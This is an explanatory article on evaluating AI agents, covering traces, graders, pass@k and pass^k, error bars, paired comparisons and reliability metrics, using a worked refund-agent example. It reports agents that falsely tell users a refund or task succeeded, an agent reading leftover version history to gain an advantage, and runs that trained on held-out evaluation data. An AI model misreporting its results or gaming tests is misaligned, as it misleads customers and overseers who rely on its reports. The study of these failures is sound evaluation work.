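# Evaluating AI agents: offline and online evals, workflow-level grading and rubric scoring

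## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, research questions, operate computer programs and answer customers. An agent evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an agent a task and applies grading logic to what it does. Developers run evals to find faults, compare a new version of an agent with the old one, and decide whether the new version is ready for release.

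According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the usual test for earlier language models consisted of one prompt, one response and a rule for grading the response. There is more to grade in an agent evaluation because an agent does more than respond.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot that answers a single prompt only produces text, so a bad answer may mislead its reader but changes nothing else. An agent, by contrast, runs in a loop. A large language model (LLM) reads the request and proposes an action, such as looking up an order. Software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before proposing the next action. The loop continues until the model ends the run or reaches a step limit. The model chooses the steps as it goes rather than following a sequence fixed by a programmer. Anthropic's *Building effective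 agents* (December 2024) describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

The software around the model is the agent harness, also known as a scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the agent as H[M], a harness H wrapped around a model M. In their account, the model only produces proposals. The harness selects what the model sees (instructions, earlier messages, descriptions of the tools), checks permissions and budgets, executes the actions it approves and handles errors. The environment is outside both and holds the files or records that the agent works on. An executed action can change the environment's state, and the next step starts from the resulting state.

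Early mistakes therefore carry over into later steps. A support agent that opens the account of the wrong Maria Lopez may then read the right policy, calculate the right refund and write a courteous confirmation, all for the wrong person. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a four-step job would be entirely right 81% of the time and a twenty-step job only 36%. Real steps are not independent, and an agent that checks its tool results can catch and fix a mistake, so these figures illustrate how errors compound but can't be used to predict how a particular agent will perform.

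### A refund and its trace

Agents have been tested on customer support since at least 2024, when *τ-bench* was published. It is a benchmark, a published set of tasks for comparing systems. Its tasks combine a database that the agent can reach only through tools, a written policy, and a simulated customer whose instructions the agent cannot see. Anthropic's 2026 guide sketches a refund task of the same kind. The example below adapts that task, with invented details and figures.

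An online shop has a support agent with four tools: `verify_identity`, `fetch_policy`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`. In every refund case the agent must verify the customer's identity, read the refund policy, refund at most $100 and send a confirmation. The middle column of the table is a trace, the full record of one attempt.

| Step | What the trace records | Refund in the shop's database after the step |
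|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports that headphones costing $84 arrived broken and asks for the money back | None |
| 2 | The agent calls `verify_identity` with an e-mail address and order number; the tool returns a match | None |
| 3 | The agent calls `fetch_policy`; the tool returns a rule allowing refunds of up to $100 for damaged goods | None |
| 4 | The agent calls `process_refund` for $84; the tool returns a success code | $84, processed |
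| 5 | The agent calls `send_confirmation`; the tool returns a success code | $84, processed |
| 6 | The agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through | $84, processed |

The right-hand column is not part of the trace. It gives the state of the environment, which a tester has to look up separately.

Anthropic's guide defines the terms that developers need for taking such a case apart, though it prefers "trial" to "run" and "transcript" to "trace".

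| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One test case with fixed inputs and stated criteria for success | The complaint about the headphones, the starting database and the four requirements |
| Run | One attempt by the agent at one task | Steps 1 to 6, once through |
| Trace | The full record of a run, with messages, tool calls and tool results | The middle column |
| Outcome | The state of the environment when the run ends | An $84 refund with the status "processed" |
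| Grader | Code, a model or a person that scores some aspect of a run | A script that looks up the refund |
| Suite | A collection of tasks that share a broad aim | Refunds, cancellations and escalations to human staff |
| Evaluation harness | The infrastructure that runs the tasks, records the traces, applies the graders and adds up the results | The program that resets the database and starts the next run |

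The two harnesses are easy to mix up, but the agent harness is part of what the evaluation harness measures.

One task can have several graders. For the refund, a script can check that the database holds a processed refund of no more than $100. A second script can search the trace for the identity check and the confirmation. A model judge (a language model used as a grader) can use a rubric, a written list of criteria, to score whether the agent explained its decision clearly. The developer can require every grader to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mix the two approaches. Since the agent may act differently on a second attempt, developers run each task several times and report figures such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do.

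### The claim and the outcome

Suppose the payment service had returned an error in step 4 and the agent had carried on regardless. The customer would have received the same closing message, but the database would have held no refund. A grader that reads only the last message would pass both this run and the original, because it checks the agent's claim that the refund was processed and not the outcome, which is the refund record in the database.

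Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark uses code to compare the final state of the environment with the required one. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with a message asserting success, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. Unlike a crash or a refusal, such a failure can go unnoticed because the customer believes the matter is closed.

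In the airline tasks, 45% of failures ended this way, as did 47% in retail but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This suggests that an independent check helps, though one domain is weak evidence. Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases such as "successfully", and people who checked 200 of the results agreed with 91.5% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

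Those runs used models from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but newer models still falsely claim success. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, required agents to state whether they had succeeded and compared their answers with the verdict of an independent verifier. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34%.

### One score for model and harness together

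Anthropic's guide states that an eval of "an agent" measures the harness and the model working together. Scores are often published under the model's name alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on *SWE-bench Pro*, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The paper compares that gap of nearly ten points with the two to four points that researchers commonly present as a meaningful advance in models.

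A harness's effect on an agent's score depends on the model and the benchmark, so it can't be subtracted as a fixed bonus. Zhang and colleagues crossed four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, 52,168 runs in all, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found no consistent leader. Harnesses affected pass rates in particular pairings, but the direction of the effect depended on the model. The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can also affect the score. The same paper cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a bare-bones adapter and 73.4% with the complete one.

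The shop therefore has a new agent if it replaces the model but keeps the harness, or if it only rewrites the tool descriptions. The old agent's scores don't carry over to the new one.

### Offline and online evals

An offline eval tests the agent on a prepared set of tasks, outside live use. For example, the shop might test its agent before each release on 200 invented refund requests, using a copy of the database.

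An online eval grades the runs an agent makes for real users. The shop might sample yesterday's refund conversations and check each against the payment records.

Offline and online evals differ in whose tasks the developer grades and when. Developers can often use the same grader for both, for example a script that compares the agent's claim of a refund with the refund record. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, an announcement from July 2026, promises metrics that run unchanged in offline experiments and online monitors. A drop in score after launch then points to the agent rather than to a change in the metric. Some graders only work offline, such as one that compares the refund with an amount the test writer set beforehand, because a real user's request has no such amount.

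Usage of these terms varies. Google Cloud's *Run offline evaluations* uses "offline" for scoring any recorded trace, including traces from production. By the definitions just given, grading a real customer's conversation is an online eval even if the grading happens a week later. The vocabulary may become more consistent. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST opened a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment and asked, among other things, which terms the field should standardise.

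### What ordinary software tests take for granted

Discussions of agent evals often use two terms from software testing. A unit test checks a small piece of a program, such as a single function, in isolation. A regression test checks that a change to the program has had no adverse consequences, including in parts the change wasn't meant to affect. Both definitions follow ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers. The two kinds of test overlap in practice because engineers rerun their old unit tests after every change to catch regressions.

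In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on how Google tests its software, Bender describes about the simplest unit test possible, which tells a calculator to subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the result is −3. A test like this usually relies on three assumptions.

The same input gives the same behaviour. If the calculator returned −3 on most days and −4 on some, a failure would no longer show that somebody had broken the code. Engineers call tests that pass and fail unpredictably "flaky", and Bender warns that even a few flaky tests in a suite of a couple of hundred can waste a lot of a team's time.

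The result does not depend on conditions that the test does not specify. Bender calls the ideal test "hermetic", meaning that it contains everything needed to set up its own environment and assumes as little as possible about the world outside, including the order in which the tests run.

An evaluator can write down the acceptable result beforehand. In an example from Google's advice on unit testing, one account holds 150 and another holds 20, so after a transfer of 100 the balances must be 50 and 120. Google advises checking these final balances rather than the particular calls the program made, because a harmless rewrite of the program can change the calls.

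All three assumptions fit agents poorly. The support agent may take different steps and reach different decisions on two identical complaints about broken headphones. The result may depend on the wording of a tool description or on what else is in the customer's account. A good reply to an angry customer can take many forms, some of which the test writer will not have thought of. The agent's tools, however, are ordinary code, so a unit test can establish that `process_refund` rejects a request for $101.

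## Non-determinism: why one run is not a measurement

If the shop gives its refund agent the complaint about the broken headphones twice, with the same instructions, tools and database, the agent may issue an $84 refund one time and transfer the case to a human colleague the other. A single run shows that the agent can do something, but not how often it does.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At high temperatures, the software picks less probable tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, which in theory removes all randomness.

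Rounding can make a model's output differ between runs. Computers store most fractions with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Running a large model involves an enormous number of such sums. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch and the type of chip can affect the order in which the hardware adds. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, list these causes and add one specific to agents, the environment, since a tool may time out in one run and respond in the next.

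Differences grow because the model bases each token on everything before it. A changed phrase can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result and affects the next step. Bjarnason and colleagues observed this at temperature 0, when an agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning but diverged at the 94th, with the agent proposing to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, the agent then searched inside one file, put the new method in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

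### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such accidents affect a published score. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a real issue in a software project and automated tests determine whether it has succeeded. They paired each of three models with two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and tested each of the six pairings at the temperature its developers recommend and again at 0. They ran each of the twelve configurations through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. In the table, a "round" is one run at each of the 500 tasks, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation between the ten rounds.

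| Model and harness | Tasks solved at the recommended temperature | Tasks solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

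Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most papers report a single round, and many report improvements of only two or three points. An unchanged agent could improve that much in a lucky round.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread between rounds, which stayed the same in two of the six pairings and grew in the other four. Runs did diverge later: for DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median pair first differed at token 56, compared with token 5 at the recommended temperature. Both points fall within roughly the first 1% of the trace. The same agent also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0, 20.4% instead of 31.4%, so a developer who tests at 0 and releases at 1.0 has not measured the released agent's performance. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applies the statistics of experiments to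 language models, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance.

All three models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and far from today's best. The strongest configuration solved 64% of the tasks, when leading models had already exceeded 80%. Run-to-run variation has to shrink when an agent passes nearly every task. On a 500-task suite, the standard deviation between rounds can be at most 2.2 points for an agent that averages 50%, and at most 1.0 for one that averages 95%. Scores can still vary more on harder tests. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, ran three full rounds with each of two newer models and found standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. When a model judge graded the same traces three times, the standard deviations were similar, at 0.95 and 0.79 points. Neither source of noise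 changed the ranking of the models, though three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

### How far one task can swing

Lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks, but not in a single run of one task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 office jobs in real business software, most of them more than 100 steps long, and awarded partial credit for the parts completed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one of these jobs, handling a staff grievance, three times from an identical starting state and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the points. In the best run it completed all the personnel records, both expenses and all three follow-up tasks.

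On another job, an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Ranking the models by the first run alone would put Qwen far ahead, while ranking them by the third would put Gemini far ahead. Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to the length of the jobs, since an agent that spends fifty steps struggling with an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left to finish. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show how large the swings can be but not how common they are. Across the whole benchmark, keeping the best of three runs instead of a single run raised the average score of four models by about 8 points.

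Three runs are also too few to describe the spread on one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of three harnesses with two open-weight models. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The standard deviation between runs within a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Rerunning a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, so the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote.

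Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated that a team comparing harnesses on the same model, with three runs of each pairing, would put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pair. Even a clear improvement was easy to miss. Replacing one of the models with a larger one from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, seven times its standard error, but comparing one run of each still favoured the smaller model 28% of the time. These figures come from one machine-learning task, but any team that compares two agents by running each once on its own work risks the same mistake.

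### pass@k and pass^k

The simplest measure of success on a task is pass@1, the share of runs that succeed. Developers also use pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, which measures how often all k succeed.

Suppose the refund agent makes ten runs at the headphones task and succeeds in eight (an invented result). Its pass@1 is 0.8. Cubing 0.8 would suggest a pass^3 of 0.51, but this shortcut comes out too high on average, because 0.8 is itself an estimate and cubing magnifies the errors on the high side more than those on the low side. The estimators that Bjarnason and colleagues use avoid the bias by counting groups of runs. If c of m runs succeeded, then

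pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. In C(8, 3) = 56 of them all three runs succeeded, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Only two runs failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and pass@3 is 1. An estimate of 1 from ten runs does not amount to certainty. An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time will still fail three times in a row in about one group out of 125.

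For a whole suite, the developer calculates the figure for each task and then averages the results. Averaging first gives a different answer, as two invented suites of two tasks each show.

| Success rates of the two tasks | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 75% and 75% | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

Both agents succeed in three runs out of four. The agent in the top row always succeeds on one kind of request, which raises its pass^3, but its failures are concentrated on the other kind, where a retry is less likely to succeed. Anthropic's guide illustrates pass^k with a 75% success rate and three trials, which gives 42%. That calculation is right for a single task or for a suite whose tasks are all equally hard, but tasks in real suites vary widely in difficulty. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1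 of 34.4%. Raising that to the fifth power predicts a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the measured figure was 15.5% because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

pass@k is the right metric when failed attempts do little harm and something can recognise the successful one. A coding agent can write five versions of a fix and let the project's tests pick the one that works. In the flight-delay experiment, keeping the best of three attempts improved the median result by 0.0081, almost as much as the larger model did. The choice needs care, though. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data set aside for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Someone who simply kept the top scorer would have been likely to keep a cheat, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka threw out the rule-breaking runs before choosing.

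The refund agent can't retry like this, because its first run already moves money. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that face customers, who expect the same treatment every time. With a pass^3 of 0.47, the agent has a 47% chance of getting all three cases right when three customers bring the same complaint. To forecast how many refunds will go wrong in a month, however, the shop needs pass@1, since each customer makes one request. Consistency is also only part of reliability, and a set of metrics from Princeton includes other aspects such as robustness and predictability.

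### The error in a suite's score

Say the shop's agent passes 75% of a 200-task suite. That number can mislead in two ways: the agent may have had a lucky day, or the test writer may have happened to choose easy tasks. The standard error measures roughly how far the score typically lies from the one that unlimited testing, on unlimited tasks of the same kind, would produce. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out the formula for N tasks with R runs each:

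standard error = √((B + W/R) / N)

B is the variance between tasks, which is large when the agent's success rate differs widely from task to task. W is the variance within tasks, averaged over the suite. A task with success rate p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is zero if the agent always passes or always fails and greatest if it passes half the time.

In the formula, R divides only W, while N divides every term. Repeating the runs therefore reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from which tasks were selected. For example, a thousand runs of the headphones complaint provide no information about how the agent handles refunds to gift cards. The next table uses an invented suite in which the agent always passes half the tasks and passes each of the others 50% of the time, so B is 0.0625 and W is 0.125.

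| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.9 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with five runs per task the shop can report 75% plus or minus 4 points. More runs per task can't bring the standard error below 1.8 points, but using the same thousand runs on a thousand different tasks brings it down to 1.4.

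A common mistake is to treat five runs at each of 200 tasks as 1,000 independent results. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.4 points when the true one is 2.1. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that behaves identically every time. Repeats then add no information, but an analyst who counts each one as a fresh observation can make any small difference look as significant as they like by repeating often enough. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 per-task averages divided by √200.

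How much repetition helps depends on the relative sizes of W and B. Zhou and colleagues gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Those models wrote a single answer at a low temperature, and repetition probably helps more with agents. The published figures for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym imply a standard error of about 2.1 points after one round and 1.5 after unlimited rounds, a reduction of roughly 30%.

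Repeats can still be good value, because somebody has to write and check each new task. Zhou and colleagues derive the most economical number of runs per task as √((W/B) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)). In the invented suite W is twice B, so if a new task costs as much as 50 runs, the shop should run each task ten times. The shop also needs repeats to measure W and to compute pass^k for any k above 1.

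B drops out of the formula only when no tasks outside the suite matter. For example, if a company has promised a regulator to handle 40 listed cases correctly, it needs to know only how it performs on those cases, and it can measure that as precisely as it likes by running enough repeats.

### Comparing two versions

Developers usually want to know something narrower than how good the agent is, namely whether the new version is better than the old one. For this they should give both versions the same tasks and subtract the scores task by task. A request that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. In the formula for the variance of a difference, the gain appears as the last term:

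variance(new − old) = variance(new) + variance(old) − 2 × covariance(new, old)

Here is an invented comparison with one run per task.

| | Old version passes | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| New version passes | 140 tasks | 18 tasks |
| New version fails | 10 tasks | 32 tasks |

The new version leads by 79% to 75%. If the shop treated the results as two unrelated samples, the standard error of that four-point lead would be 4.2 points. Pairing the tasks reduces it to 2.6. The confidence interval still runs from about −1 to +9 points, so the shop can't rule out that nothing has improved. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 28 tasks on which the versions disagree and leads to the same conclusion. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and 28 tosses would split 18 to 10 or more unevenly about 18% of the time.

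*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a lead like this that nearly disappeared when the runs were repeated. One configuration led another by 0.054 across five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three fresh runs per configuration, the lead was 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the difference on that task was exactly zero. Jarmak also warns that matching names don't make two results a valid pair. In one planned experiment, one side would have worked on a modified copy of the code and the other on the original, so subtracting one score from the other would not have cancelled out the task's difficulty.

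Repeating runs improves paired comparisons far more than it improves a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that, once the tasks are paired, variation between runs usually exceeds variation between tasks. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must be 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison of single runs to distinguish them, but 2 to 4 points are enough with pairing and averaged runs. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the task noise was only about a sixth of the run noise. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that variation in difficulty dominates the error in a single score, because that variation cancels when two similar versions face the same tasks. It cancels less well when the versions are good at different things.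 Experiments on live customers generally can't use this kind of pairing, since each customer meets only one version, so they need much larger samples.

A power analysis tells the developer in advance how many runs a comparison needs. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. Bjarnason and colleagues aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, which leads to

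n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where n is the number of rounds for each agent, σ the standard deviation between rounds and Δ the difference to detect. In their experiment the median σ was 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point improvement then takes 9 rounds of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the work. A five-point improvement takes 2. These counts allow for run noise on a fixed set of tasks, so they can establish that one agent is better on those 500 tasks but not that it would also win on 500 others. By a similar calculation, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka would have needed between 39 and 113 runs per pairing to confirm the differences between harnesses that they saw in their comparison of the smaller and larger models.

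Few teams can afford that, and many don't need to. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small suite to detect. Later improvements are smaller, so the suite has to grow. Jarmak recommends running each task at least three times and setting beforehand the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the shop would only switch to a more expensive model for a gain of three points, and its suite can't detect a gain smaller than six, it can't use a result of "no significant difference" to decide whether to switch.

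### Haven't software engineers solved this already?

Experienced testers may object that this problem is familiar and that existing tools and more patience can handle it. Large test suites have always contained flaky tests, and engineers rerun them. Engineers also test programs with random inputs and know how to check software that uses random numbers. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, cites research that puts flaky failures at 2% to 16% of all test failures in large projects.

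Each run should start from a clean environment, for the same reason that Bender wants tests to be hermetic. Anthropic reports that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together, so they no longer count as independent evidence. Leftover files can also inflate a score. In some internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

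Property-based testing also carries over to agents. It replaces a single expected answer with a rule that must hold for every input, and a program then generates many inputs to find one that breaks the rule. For the refund agent, the rules might be that no refund exceeds $100 and that an identity check comes before any refund. These rules apply whatever route the agent takes. Metamorphic testing, a related method, checks how results should relate to each other. For example, changing the customer's name should not change the refund amount. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends both methods as foundations for testing agents, together with techniques for testing probabilistic programs. It adds that no comprehensive framework yet handles the randomness of models, tools, memory and environment together.

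Retrying a test until it passes is a habit from ordinary software that does not carry over to agents. With a flaky test, the engineer assumes that the program is sound and the test is at fault, and so accepts one pass in three attempts. Doing the same with an agent replaces pass@1 with pass@3 without making the change explicit. An agent that botches half of all refunds would pass 87.5% of the time if allowed up to three attempts. *AgentAssay* treats flakiness in ordinary software as a defect to remove, and non-determinism in agents as a feature that the test has to accommodate. The result of an agent test is a rate, and the developer has to decide which rate is acceptable and how many runs are needed to establish it. *AgentAssay* saves runs with a sequential test, which weighs the evidence as results come in and stops once it clearly favours one answer.

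Property-based tests can also pass when an agent only sometimes breaks a rule. If the agent breaks the $100 rule in 1% of runs, it will pass ten runs in a row about 90% of the time. Even twenty passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%. If a rule must never fail, it is better to enforce it in the code of `process_refund`, where a unit test can check it, than to rely on the model to follow it.

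Unit tests also suit most of the harness, even the code that reads the model's unpredictable output. A tester can replace the model with a script that returns a fixed output, then check how the harness responds. The script might call a nonexistent tool, supply badly formatted arguments, or request the same refund twice. One project described in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) uses such tests to check that its harness rejects malformed file paths and invalid sub-agent names.

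Developers neglect this part of the work. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness code that depends on a model's output in ten popular open-source agents. This code made up about 22% of all lines on average, and the projects' own tests executed only 44% of it. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in it, the tests detected 34% of them, with individual projects ranging from 4% to 71%. Better tests, which the researchers generated automatically, found 122 bugs in the harnesses, 88 of them previously unknown, and the developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. In an eval, such a bug looks like another unexplained agent failure, but a unit test can expose it in a single run without calling a model.

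## Context dependence: wording, tools and surroundings

An agent's result depends on many conditions that a test leaves unspecified, which breaks another assumption of ordinary software testing. Customers can describe the same broken headphones in many ways, and the shop's agent relies on tools, a harness, a server and a model that all change over time. The table gives invented examples.

| What changes | Example for the refund agent |
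|---|---|
| Wording of the request | One customer writes "Please refund the $84 for my broken headphones", another "The headphones came in two pieces and I'm not sure what to do now" |
| Format and faults of the tools | After an update, `process_refund` expects `refundAmount` instead of `refund_amount`, or `fetch_policy` times out |
| Harness and computing resources | A new version of the harness deletes old messages to save space, and the refund policy disappears with them |
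| Model or data | The provider replaces the model, or the shop lowers its refund limit from $100 to $75 |

The correct outcome is still an $84 refund after a change in wording, a renamed field or a move to a different server. New data can change the correct outcome. With the $75 limit, for example, the agent should no longer pay the refund, so the tester has to update the expected result before running the task again.

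### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) tested how well agents cope with several of these changes. It ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other benchmark was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which left out tasks with known errors.

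Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then rephrased each task in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, and altered the tools' interfaces. For example, a flight's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", with a new field name and an extra layer of formatting. They grouped their measurements into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

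| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Results, actions and costs of the five identical runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | The agent's own rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
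| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A model judge's reading of the traces |

A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run ends the same way, 0 if exactly half succeed, and 0.36 if 80% succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

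Unlike pass^k, this measure gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always handles the same 60% of tasks correctly and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds 60% of the time on every task and scores 0.04. The shop can find the first agent's weak spots and send those cases to human staff, but the second agent might fail on any case. Five runs is a small sample, and it makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time at random scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0.

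The robustness ratio is simpler. If the refund agent passes 80% of tasks as written and 60% after rephrasing, its ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the new conditions. A fall from 20% to 15% also gives 0.75, so the ratio means little without the accuracy.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures. An agent that reports 70% every time and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but the shop can't use its ratings to decide which refunds to check. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, covers both. The researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher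 is better.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint instead of including it in the average, because rare, severe harms matter most and an average hides them. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes the worst possible harm in the other 1% therefore scores 0.99, and including that score in the average would make the agent look more reliable.

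### Two years of new models

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

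Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, which is a problem for a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds.

Most models handled tool faults and altered interfaces almost as well as normal conditions, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a timeout seems more serious than a reworded sentence.

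The study lists several limits. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each ran in only one harness. The safety scores depend on a model judge, GPT-4o, which can make mistakes. The study also includes no models newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its account of slow progress may not hold for later ones.

### Which changes of wording matter

The Princeton paraphrases imitated people typing in a hurry, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models handled them well on τ-bench, but several lost accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a τ-bench task allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the effect of a slight misreading. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search.

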